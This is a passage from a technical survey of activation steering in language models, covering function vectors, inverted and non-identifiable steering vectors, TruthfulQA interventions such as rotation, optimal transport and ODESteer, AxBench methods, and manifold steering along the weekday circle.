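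A high A_mlp also doesn't show that the model represents the answer, because the network may have learned the task itself. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", the network gave the right token more than half the time at layer 1. It could do this by detecting the last word and learning which word comes next. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address this problem.

The first regime is also too pessimistic, because an interchange intervention can supply information that an activation lacks. Liu's medical study uses the same three regimes but changes both measures that define them, so its label for overthinking errors isn't directly comparable with Billa's.

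### Steering when the lens finds no answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that steering often worked when the logit lens could not find the answer, although Nadaf had expected it to fail in those cases. The steering used *function vectors*. A function vector is the mean activation at the end of prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the mean for prompts without examples. Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

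Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A task counted as steerable if accuracy with the vector exceeded 10%, and as decodable if the lens at some layer had the right token in its top ten for more than 10% of unsteered prompts. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both steerable and decodable, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only decodable and 1 was neither.

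The most striking example is naming capital cities with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. A function vector raised accuracy from 8% without steering to 88% with the best prompt template, layer and strength. The average over eight templates was 66.5%. The right token was in the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts.

Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. The lens was scored only on the next token, but a steered reply counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in its first five tokens. Even after steering, the lens found the capital in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. At the last layer, the lens is the same as the model's own output, so the capital can rarely have been the first token of the reply, presumably because the model began with other words. Another task, naming a word's first letter, accounts for three of the ten cases. A reply passed if the letter appeared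 anywhere in its first three tokens, so repeating the word could be enough.

Nadaf also tried stronger decoders. A tuned lens that could only rescale and shift each coordinate closed just one of the gaps. A small neural network, checked against a control with shuffled answers, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Nadaf concludes that the information in these five was nonlinearly encoded. But the decoders did not include an ordinary linear probe, so a linear map might have recovered it too. In three of the other five cases, the task was to name an object's colour, and the network did no better than its control because there were so few colours to choose from.

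The function vectors still show that Billa's explanation does not cover all steering. The same vector makes the model name a different capital for each country, so it can't just point towards one answer. When Nadaf applied the output matrix to the vectors, the top tokens were mostly meaningless fragments, even for vectors that gave over 90% accuracy. The vectors worked best in fairly early layers, so the model could still look up the answer in the many layers that followed. Billa's rule applies more naturally to vectors that push towards one particular token near the end of the model.

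A fixed vector can therefore correct many errors with different right answers if the model knows the answers and has only failed to recognise the task. This failure is unlikely to explain most medical exam errors, because the question makes the task clear. Function vectors are also unreliable across models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested them and two other steering methods on up to 36 models, and found no improvement in many models and worse performance in some.

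### Vectors that steer the opposite way

A direction can also detect a concept well and suppress it when added. Suppose the activation is again (c, t), where t is a copy of c, but the model now answers "yes" when 2c − t is positive. On ordinary inputs, 2c − t equals c, so t still predicts every answer. But increasing t alone pushes the answer towards "no".

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026, *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*) found vectors that behave like this in the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between token positions. They call these *inverted steering vectors*. For each head, they computed the difference of means between examples with and without a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal. They kept vectors that detected the concept with an AUROC of at least 0.8 and steered with each at more than 40 strengths.

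For each of 15 combinations of model and concept, Torop and colleagues selected the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest regular ones, then tested them on new questions. One inverted vector in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding more of it steadily made the model less likely to choose such answers. The 45 inverted and 45 regular vectors don't show how common inversion is, because the researchers selected equal numbers of each.

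They could also predict whether a vector was regular or inverted without generating text. They steered one head and measured whether the activations of later heads moved towards or away from those heads' own vectors for the concept. The average movement, which they call the *spoof score*, was usually positive for regular vectors and negative for inverted ones. Its sign alone classified 82% of the vectors correctly. Torop and colleagues treat the score as a diagnostic, not an explanation of why inversion occurs.

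They then used the score to improve *inference-time intervention*, which steers the heads that best detect a concept by pushing each one in the direction that detects it. Reversing the direction for heads with negative scores improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments on open-ended text, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all on Qwen. Some steering failures may therefore be fixable just by changing the vector's sign. Valentino and colleagues, for example, got the best results from one Llama model by subtracting their vector.

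### Different vectors with the same effect

When a vector does work as intended, people often describe it as the direction in which the model represents the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that its effects can't justify this. For a small push, the output scores change by about αJv, where J is the same sensitivity matrix as in Shafran and Geva's formula. If J sends some vector n to zero, then

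J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

so v and v + n have the same effect. In the original example of the unused copy, J is (1, 0) and ignores t. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) therefore change the output equally, and no test of the output could show which is "the" direction for the answer.

The proof assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for J to exist, that the prompts are varied, and that steering can affect the output. It also assumes that the push is small enough for the linear approximation, and that J maps at least one direction to zero. This last condition is too loose, because J depends on the prompt, and two vectors are equivalent only if J maps their difference to zero on every prompt. Suppose J is (1, 0) for one prompt and (0, 1) for another. Each maps a direction to zero, but they have no such direction in common, so the two prompts together determine v. Shafran and Geva found the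 output sensitive to a few dozen directions, which may also differ between prompts.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94% of the dimensions have no effect on the output. They base this on how much activations vary along each direction, but that variation doesn't show whether later layers use that direction.

#### Testing the equivalence

In their main experiment, they added random vectors of length 1, perpendicular to the steering vector, while steering two models towards traits such as politeness. Classifiers found an average difference of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations in the resulting text, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. But a vector of length 1 may be short compared with the steering vector. In another test on different kinds of prompts, the differences reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

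The output scores themselves were not equivalent. When the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, adding it moved the scores 54 to 105% as far as the steering vector had. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved them further still. This is expected because replacement removes one effect as well as adding another. If the two effects are equally large and perpendicular, then by Pythagoras' theorem adding a vector should move the scores 1/√2, or 0.71, times as far as replacing one. The measured ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

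They also compared each difference of means with the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, but steering with either gave text with similar sentiment. If perpendicular components had no effect, the two vectors should have pushed sentiment in opposite directions. Perhaps the results were similar because neither vector changed the classifier's score much.

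These experiments support a weaker claim than the proof does, that quite different vectors can get similar results on a particular measure. Even the weaker claim means we can't infer that v is *the* politeness direction merely because adding v makes text more polite. Vectors with the same effect can also have a low cosine. For example, the cosine of (1, 0) and (1, 5) is only 0.20. So the low cosines between detecting and steering directions in the study of invented names do not by themselves show that the directions work differently, though the steering results do. Liu's specificity ratio has the same weakness, and nonlinear maps can be even less unique.

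### Variation from one input to another

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) provides better evidence that different vectors can perform equally well on average. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about a behaviour such as preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones. For every behaviour, Braun computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, examples or the answer. The cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour were between 0.07 and 0.86, but the vectors had similar average effects and no kind of prompt was clearly best.

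On individual questions, however, the vectors often had different effects. For some pairs of prompt types, the effects were negatively correlated across questions. The vectors therefore weren't equivalent in Venkatesh and Kurapath's strict sense, which requires the same output for every prompt.

About a third of the time, steering lowered the intended answer's score relative to the other answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, so the least reliable vectors did no better than one that shifted answers at random.

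Braun found two properties of the training activations that predicted steering reliability. The first is how closely the training examples agree on a direction. The steering vector s is the average of one activation difference per training question, so differences that point in different directions partly cancel and make s shorter. If all the differences have length L, their average cosine with s is ‖s‖/L. The differences were about twice as long as s for the most steerable behaviours (an average cosine of about 0.5) and more than four times as long for the least steerable (less than 0.25).

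The second predictor is how well the activations for the two answers separate along s, measured as the distance between their means relative to their spread. Both predictors correlated significantly with larger average effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction. Unlike A_lin, neither requires a single right token. But the evidence comes from one model, and Braun did not use either one to predict results for new behaviours.

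Separation along the best possible direction is less informative. The Fisher discriminant separated the two answers completely even for a behaviour that was hard to steer, but Braun measured this on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the discriminant. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when the model represents a behaviour nonlinearly and a single direction approximates it poorly. Low agreement shows that one vector fits the examples poorly, but not that the representation is nonlinear. Unrelated differences between the questions would also lower agreement, and a linear map can shift each activation differently, as in the earlier example of two classes with the same mean. When agreement is low, a matrix is therefore worth trying before a nonlinear intervention.

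## False answers on TruthfulQA: rotation, transport and flow

Besides using a matrix instead of adding a vector, researchers have rotated activations, mapped one distribution of activations onto another, and moved activations step by step along a path. A common test for these methods is TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common falsehoods, such as whether Apple computers can get viruses. Several of the methods score higher on it than fixed vectors do. But they often also adapt their strength to the input or learn from more data, so the scores alone don't show how much the transformation itself contributes.

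### How TruthfulQA scores answers

TruthfulQA has a multiple-choice part and an open-ended part. In the multiple-choice part, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each of several reference answers, some true and some false, and the model writes nothing. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) describes three scores. MC1 is 1 if the best true answer is more probable than every false one, and 0 otherwise. MC2 is the true answers' share of the total probability of all the reference answers. MC3 is the fraction of true answers that are more probable than the most probable false one. If two true answers have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 and the only false one has 0.02, then MC1 is 1, MC2 is 0.67 and MC3 is 0.5.

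In the open-ended part, one judge model classifies each written answer as true or false, and another classifies it as informative or not. The usual summary score, True×Info, is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative, so a model can't score well by always declining to answer.

If half the answers are true and half are informative, this product is 25%, but the share of answers that are both could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. The product can also rise a lot without a large rise in truthfulness, if more of the answers are informative.

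Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The original judges, two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, are no longer available, so Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, and You and colleagues used judges based on Llama 2. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* trained its own judges from GPT-4.1-nano. Baselines differ even with the same judges. Without steering, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a True×Info of 36.2% in You and colleagues' tests and 45.0% in Zhao and colleagues', a difference as large as many of the gains from steering.

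Most of these methods also learn from some TruthfulQA questions and are tested on others. This prevents a method from memorising the answers, but it could still learn how the benchmark's false answers tend to sound, which may not help with other falsehoods.

### Inference-time intervention, the additive baseline

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which Torop and colleagues improved by reversing some of its vectors. To make answers more truthful, the method finds the attention heads whose linear probes best separate true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each head's output at every token the model generates.

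You et al. found that with this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share of true answers rose from 83.7% to 99.6%, but its share of informative answers fell from 88.9% to 68.1%. As a result, True×Info fell from 74.4% to 67.8%. It also fell on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 48.2% to 40.3%, again because fewer answers were informative.

The prompt probably contributed to this. It instructed the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, so they could easily avoid falsehoods by declining more often. In one example, a model with additive steering gave this reply when asked about investments with no risk at all, though a better answer would have been that there are none.

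A method that Zhao and colleagues also call inference-time intervention raised True×Info from 45.0% to 54.4% on the base Llama model, while You and colleagues' version lowered it from 36.2% to 35.6%. Zhao and colleagues added a probe's weights to the residual stream at one layer, rather than to selected attention heads, and tuned the strength. So "inference-time intervention" can refer to quite different methods in a results table.

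### Rotating towards the truthful direction

Spherical Steering starts from the same information as additive steering. It takes the difference of means between true and false answers and scales it to length 1. Call this vector μ, and let θ be the angle between μ and the activation h. The method turns h towards μ by a fraction t of that angle and keeps its length:

h′ = ‖h‖ × [sin((1 − t)θ) × h/‖h‖ + sin(tθ) × μ] / sin θ.

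With t = 0 the activation stays where it is, and with t = 1 it points exactly along μ.

Suppose h is (10, 0) and μ is (0, 1), at a right angle to h. Adding 5μ gives (10, 5), which is 26.6° from h and has length 11.2. Rotating h by the same 26.6° gives (8.94, 4.47), which has length 10. The second vector is just the first one, shortened. This holds in general. For t below 1, the rotation gives the same direction as adding λμ, with

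λ = ‖h‖ sin(tθ) / sin((1 − t)θ),

and then restoring the original length. For any one activation, then, rotation differs from addition only in length. Across many activations it also differs in strength, because λ depends on the length and angle of each one.

A gate varies the strength further by computing δ = −tanh(κ cos θ), where κ controls how sharply δ responds to the angle. δ is close to 1 when the activation points away from μ and close to −1 when it points towards μ. If δ is at or below a threshold β, the gate sets t to 0. Otherwise, t = α(δ − β)/(1 − β), where α is the maximum fraction of the angle to rotate. Spherical Steering therefore mostly leaves activations alone if they already point towards μ, as MERA does with activations that have low error scores.

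#### Whether keeping the length helps

You et al. argue that addition disrupts the model by changing the length of its activations. But in these models, the next layer begins by normalising its input, which removes overall length. It therefore computes the same thing from (10, 5) as from (8.94, 4.47), which differ only in length.

The length still has some effect because the layer adds its result to the residual stream itself, not to the normalised copy. If that result is (0, −2), the two activations become (10, 3) and (8.94, 2.47), which are 16.7° and 15.5° from the original direction. A longer activation is harder for later layers to turn. The effect is small here, but it would be larger for a stronger push, and it can build up over many layers.

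You et al. found that the average length of activations differed by less than 1% between true and false answers at every layer. This suggests that length carries little information about truth, but it doesn't suggest that changing the length does harm. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested the effect of changing length more directly by varying length and direction separately. The concepts it studied were represented mainly by direction. But modest changes in length could substantially affect perplexity and general abilities, even when the direction-based concept score stayed the same. Keeping the length fixed may therefore reduce side effects, though this doesn't explain why rotation would correct more answers.

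You et al. didn't run the decisive control, which would be to add λμ with the same gate and compare the results with and without restoring the length. They did compare rotation with addition at equal "collapse", measured by how many directions the activations effectively occupy, and rotation had 8 to 10 points higher multiple-choice accuracy. They say they switched off the gate for this test by setting β to 0.999. By their formula, that would switch off nearly all the steering, so they may have meant −0.999. Even then, t would be close to α(δ + 1)/2, which still depends on the activation. The test therefore doesn't clearly separate the benefit of rotation from that of adapting the strength.

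In another test on Qwen, You and colleagues compared gated rotation with uniform rotation. Uniform rotation still beat the additive methods on multiple choice, but its True×Info score for written answers fell sharply once the strength α exceeded 0.6. With the gate, the score remained stable up to the maximum α of 1.

Sadeghi and Becker also tried a gated rotation in their comparison of probing and steering directions. Where they could compare them, the best steering directions were again closer to the difference of means than the best probing directions, so rotation doesn't remove the mismatch between probing and steering. They didn't run an ungated version either.

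#### More truth or fewer refusals

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Spherical Steering raised the average of the three multiple-choice scores from 38.2% to 53.2%, compared with 42.0% for inference-time intervention. For written answers, True×Info rose from 48.2% to 54.6%, entirely because informativeness rose from 58.6% to 66.6%. Truthfulness stayed about the same (82.3% before and 82.1% after).

Rotating at three layers instead of one made this clearer. True×Info rose from 52.2% to 74.4%, while truthfulness fell from 82.9% to 80.3%. The model had mainly stopped declining to answer, and some of its new answers were poor. When asked what happens if you watch a pot of water on the stove, it wrote that the water "will not boil if you don't watch it".

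The base version of Llama became more truthful but somewhat less informative. The table shows the results as You et al. increased α, with β fixed at −0.05.

| α | MC1 | True | Informative | True×Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2% |
| 0.4 | 32.4% | 48.8% | 96.5% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.6 | 37.1% | 75.4% | 71.6% | 54.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 93.6% | 25.3% | 23.7% |
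| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

As steering got stronger, the multiple-choice score, MC1, kept rising well past the point where the written answers became useless. A higher MC1 means that true answers have become more probable relative to false ones, but the model may still write something else. At α = 0.4, however, truthfulness rose by 11 points with no loss of informativeness, so moderate steering did correct some answers.

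Prompting was also competitive. On Qwen, five worked examples in the prompt gave a True×Info of 76.9%, compared with 77.8% for Spherical Steering.

### Matching the spread as well as the mean

Adding the difference of means moves the average false-answer activation to the average true-answer activation, but leaves the spread of the activations unchanged. *Optimal transport* looks for a map that turns the whole false-answer distribution into the true-answer distribution while minimizing the average squared distance the points move.

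For two normal distributions in one dimension, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, this map is

T(x) = m₂ + (s₂/s₁)(x − m₁).

If the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, then T(x) = 3 + 0.5x. This maps a point at −2, two standard deviations below the source mean, to 2, which is also two standard deviations below the target mean. Adding 3 would move the point to 1, four standard deviations below the target mean, where natural activations are very rare.

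The map 3 − 0.5x would produce the same target distribution but reverse the order of the points. Its average squared movement is 11.25, compared with 9.25 for 3 + 0.5x, so 3 + 0.5x is the optimal transport map. Neither map uses information about which true answer belongs with which false one, so matching the distributions can make activations look typical of true answers without making any particular answer true.

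Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. Linear-AcT applies the one-dimensional formula to each coordinate separately. MiMiC treats the activations as multidimensional normal distributions, so its matrix can also use correlations between coordinates. These correlations matter in the earlier example of two classes with the same mean. Each coordinate also had the same spread in both classes, so Linear-AcT would leave all four points where they were. Both methods multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant, so they are linear interventions by the definitions used here.

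Comparing Linear-AcT with the difference of means nearly isolates the effect of the transformation, because both used the same data and layer, neither trained a network, and Linear-AcT stores only one extra number per coordinate. Linear-AcT's True×Info was higher by 0.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by about 0.1 points on three other models. Adjusting the spread therefore added almost nothing, perhaps because true and false answers already have similar spreads.

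MiMiC was less consistent. It beat the difference of means by 2.2 points on two models, but was 0.4 and 2.6 points worse on the others. On Llama, it gave more true answers (59.0% against 53.2%) but fewer informative ones (91.4% against 97.2%).

Newer transport methods steer more strongly, but they sometimes badly harm the model's general performance. *Steering by Influence* (2026) weights training examples unequally when fitting the map. One version often scored well on truthfulness but considerably worsened MMLU accuracy and perplexity, while another largely preserved both. Leaving the first and last layers unsteered reduced both the steering effect and the damage. Methods other than transport can have the same problem. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that several strong methods improved TruthfulQA scores but substantially lowered scores on MMLU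 and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### Following a velocity field

A *flow* moves an activation h in many small steps. A *velocity field* v gives a direction and speed for every point in activation space, and h follows the equation dh/dt = v(h). In practice, a program repeats the update h ← h + εv(h) with a small step size ε. The result is the same as adding one vector if v is the same everywhere, but the direction can change along the way if v varies.

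ODESteer gets its velocity field from a logistic regression trained on nonlinear features of the activations. The regression estimates log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of true-answer and false-answer activations. The velocity at each point has length 1 and points in the direction that raises this estimate fastest. ODESteer moves the activation along this field in ten steps of length T/10, so T is the total length of the path.

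The earlier example with equal means shows how this can help. Class A was (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B was (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Let the score be −xy, which is positive for B. At (x, y) it rises fastest in the direction (−y, −x). Starting near the first A point, at (1, 0.9), a single step of length 2 passes through the B region and ends at (−0.34, −0.59), in the same quadrant as the other A point. Ten steps of length 0.2, recomputing the direction each time, start the same way but bend and end at (0.77, −0.73), close to a B point.

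The bend matters only because it leads to a better endpoint. The next layer receives only the final activation, so jumping straight to (0.77, −0.73) would have the same effect on the model. Some methods, by contrast, steer along a fitted curve so that the intermediate points are meaningful.

Zhao and colleagues compared ODESteer with eight other methods, all applied at the same layer of each model. The table shows True×Info for most of these methods, averaged over three runs.

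| Method | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.0% | 39.3% | 45.0% | 65.9% |
| Probe weights, added | 34.7% | 46.4% | 54.4% | 65.8% |
| Difference of means, added | 35.0% | 45.9% | 51.7% | 67.9% |
| Linear-AcT | 35.1% | 46.0% | 52.4% | 68.1% |
| MiMiC | 37.2% | 45.5% | 53.9% | 65.3% |
| Rotation with a learned angle | 36.0% | 50.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
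| TruthFlow | 34.1% | 49.5% | 51.8% | 68.6% |
| ODESteer, one step | 40.8% | 58.1% | 62.1% | Not reported |
| ODESteer, ten steps | 42.2% | 59.9% | 63.2% | 70.7% |

ODESteer did best on all four models, beating the next best method on each by an average of 5.7 points. The gain was in truthfulness. On Llama, true answers rose from 46.2% to 67.0%, while informative ones fell only from 97.4% to 94.4%. TruthFlow also uses a flow, training a neural network to produce a correction for each activation, but on Llama it did no better than the difference of means.

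#### What produced ODESteer's gain

Most of ODESteer's gain came from a better direction rather than from following a path over several steps. The one-step version uses the same nonlinear classifier, so its direction also depends on the activation, but it takes a single step of the full length. On Llama, this version accounts for 7.7 of ODESteer's 8.8-point advantage over the probe weights. The other nine steps add 1.1 points on Llama, 1.8 on Mistral and 1.4 on Falcon.

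Whether that direction had to be nonlinear is less certain. ODESteer scales each activation to length 1 before computing its features, of which there are 8,000. For two scaled activations x and y, the features approximate a similarity of

(0.1 x·y + 1)² = 1 + 0.2 x·y + 0.01 (x·y)².

The squared term is at most a twentieth as large as the linear one. Training could still have made it important, but the classifier may be close to a linear probe on rescaled activations. Rescaling can also strengthen logistic regression's usual regularisation, and stronger regularisation tends to move a probe's direction towards the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker found that such directions steer better.

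The difference of means did worse than ODESteer, but Zhao and colleagues apparently added it at its natural length, while they tuned the strength of ODESteer and of the probe weights. A difference of means with a tuned strength, or a linear probe on the rescaled activations with the same tuning, would show how much of the gain depends on the squared term.

### AxBench and the prompting baseline

TruthfulQA tests one kind of behaviour, but AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a method can make a model bring any of thousands of concepts into its answers. A judge model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean, 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F), which is low if any of the three is low. In the original tests, asking for the concept in the prompt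 beat all the steering methods.

On Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored 0.73, far above the difference of means (0.18) and sparse autoencoder features (0.15), according to figures collected by Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Steering Vector*. Linear-AcT, which Jin and colleagues ran themselves, scored 0.14 at one layer and 0.19 at all layers.

#### A flow that reads a description of the concept

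Jin and colleagues' method, FLAS, also follows a velocity field, but a neural network computes the velocity from the activation, the elapsed time and a written description of the concept. The update is

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c),

where c is the description, N is the number of steps (normally three) and T controls the strength. The network is one transformer block, with 98 million parameters for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It learns from about 16,000 concepts by predicting the text of answers that express them. It can then steer towards concepts it has never seen.

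On unseen concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On Gemma-2-9B it scored 1.113, compared with 1.091. The improvement on the 2B model is clear, but the 9B result is close to a tie. The 95% interval for FLAS on the 2B model is about ±0.05, more than twice its lead on the 9B model. The prompting scores also come from earlier papers, and Jin and colleagues had to choose their own unseen concepts because AxBench's list isn't public. Differences between the two sets could easily account for a lead of 0.02.

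The amount of training data mattered a great deal, and FLAS overtook the prompting score only after learning from somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. The size of the network mattered less. HyperSteer, a network that instead produces one vector for each concept, has more than 26 times as many parameters as FLAS but scored only 0.608 on unseen concepts with the smaller model.

Jin and colleagues also varied the number of steps. FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, and further steps made no significant difference. The number of parameters was the same in each case, so extra parameters can't explain the gain. But taking three steps means running the block three times, which makes the network deeper and triples the computation. A single step through three stacked blocks would be a fairer control. Jin and colleagues tested stacked blocks only with three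 steps, where stacking didn't help.

The paths that FLAS learned bend sharply near the beginning, and the total shift differs between tokens, with an average cosine of 0.29. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved, multi-step interventions that vary by position, but the paths one network learned don't establish that such interventions are necessary. As with ODESteer, the later layers receive only the endpoints, so the shape of a path doesn't affect them. The variation between tokens is more relevant because it changes what those layers receive, and a fixed vector can't reproduce it.

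#### Changing the attention weights

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains small changes to the four matrices in each attention layer that determine which tokens the layer reads from and what it copies, instead of adding anything directly to the activations. Each matrix W becomes W + λAB⊤, where A and B are narrow matrices and λ is fixed at 1. Training uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one, which expresses the requested concept, more likely relative to the other.

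These changes are the same for every input, but their effect isn't. In the simplest case, with one attention head and no encoding of position, the score that determines how much token i reads from token j changes by

zᵢMzⱼ⊤ / √d,

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the tokens' normalised activations, M combines the original and trained matrices, and d is the number of dimensions. The change therefore depends on both tokens. If token j belongs to the description of the concept, the model can read more or less from it depending on what it is currently writing.

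MetaSteer beat prompting on AxBench in all six models tested, scoring 1.51 against 1.05 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.52 against 1.24 on Gemma-2-9B. The improvement was smallest on Qwen3-4B, where it scored 1.59 against 1.53. These scores shouldn't be compared with those of FLAS, because prompting on Gemma-2-2B scored 1.05 here but 0.76 in Jin and colleagues' comparison. The two figures differ probably because Jafari and colleagues seem to have averaged each of the three scores across answers before taking the harmonic mean. For example, if one answer scores 2, 2 and 2 and another scores 0, 2 and 2, their harmonic means are 2 and 0, which average 1. Averaging the scores first gives 1, 2 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.5.

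Newer methods have therefore overtaken simple prompting on AxBench, at least on models of up to 9 billion parameters. But MetaSteer is a form of fine-tuning, so comparing it with prompting means comparing a model trained on many concepts with one that had no extra training. This comparison doesn't show that acting on attention is better than acting on activations. To test that, one would want to train a fixed vector or a FLAS-style network on the same pairs of answers. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning.

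Neither FLAS nor MetaSteer has been shown to correct false answers. Jafari and colleagues used TruthfulQA only to check for side effects, and the multiple-choice scores of their six main models changed by −0.4 to +2.9 points. Expressing a requested concept is in one respect easier than correcting a false answer, because the request specifies what the answer should contain, whereas a correction has to draw on information already in the model.

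Jafari and colleagues also compared MetaSteer's average shift for each of 150 concepts with the difference of means for the same concept. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as switching to another language or output format, and less well for changes such as framing an argument differently. They point out that low agreement doesn't rule out some other fixed vector. But it fits the idea that a fixed vector works best when every input needs a similar change.

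## Days of the week: steering along a curve

For some concepts, the points along a steering path matter as well as the endpoint, because they represent intermediate values. Days of the week are the most closely studied case. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in a circle in calendar order, and the twelve months in another. They found the circles by grouping sparse autoencoder features with similar vectors and looking at the part of each activation that a group reconstructs.

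Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle to test whether the models use it. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the starting day's token to a point on a circle. They moved that point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the other day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the models use the circle for this task. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

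### A curve that linear probes can read

Engels and colleagues call the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane. It is "not one-dimensionally linear" because no single direction can represent it, but linear probes can still read it.

If the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, about 51.4° apart, with Monday at (1, 0), then a linear probe with weights (1, 0) gives Monday a score of 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, and the other days negative scores. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out only Monday. The same threshold works for any other day if the probe's weights are that day's coordinates.

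Linear probes on this plane can still fail for other properties. Suppose a class meets on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. A straight line divides the circle into two unbroken arcs, but there are days off between the class days, so no line separates class days from days off. Whether a linear probe works depends on how a property's values are arranged along the curve, not just on whether the curve bends.

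The circle also shows why a fixed vector can fail. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, so Friday moves back a day instead of forward. Rotating the plane by 51.4°, which is linear but not additive, moves each day forward by one.

### Manifold steering

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested whether moving an activation along such a curve gives more natural outputs than moving it in a straight line. The experiments used questions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and ages, such as "What day is two days after Monday?". They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the answer.

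To build the curve, they reduced the activations to the 64 directions with the most variation and averaged those with the same correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the average for Wednesday. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made from cubic polynomials, that passes through every average. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.

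They fitted a second curve, a spline, to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens combined. They averaged the lists that shared a correct answer, then took the square root of each probability before fitting the spline, because the ordinary distance between square roots is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The weekday outputs also form a loop, since the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to its main answer.

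Let h₀ and h₁ be the average activations for two answers. The straight path between them is

π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁,

where t runs from 0 to 1. For the curved path, let s(u) be the activation at position u on the curve, and let u₀ and u₁ be the positions of the two answers. The path is

π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

The straight path averages two activations, while the curved path averages two positions on the curve and uses the activation at the resulting position. Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along each path, replaced the model's own activation with each one, and averaged the resulting outputs over 16 prompts. Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but often jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line.

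The table gives three comparisons. The first is the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The second is the distance from the steered outputs p to the nearest point q on the output curve, measured as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two match. The third comes from a reverse test, described below.

| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
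|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Distance correlation, straight lines | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from natural outputs, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from natural outputs, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse test, R² of the path found | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Reverse test, R² of a straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

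#### How much the comparisons show

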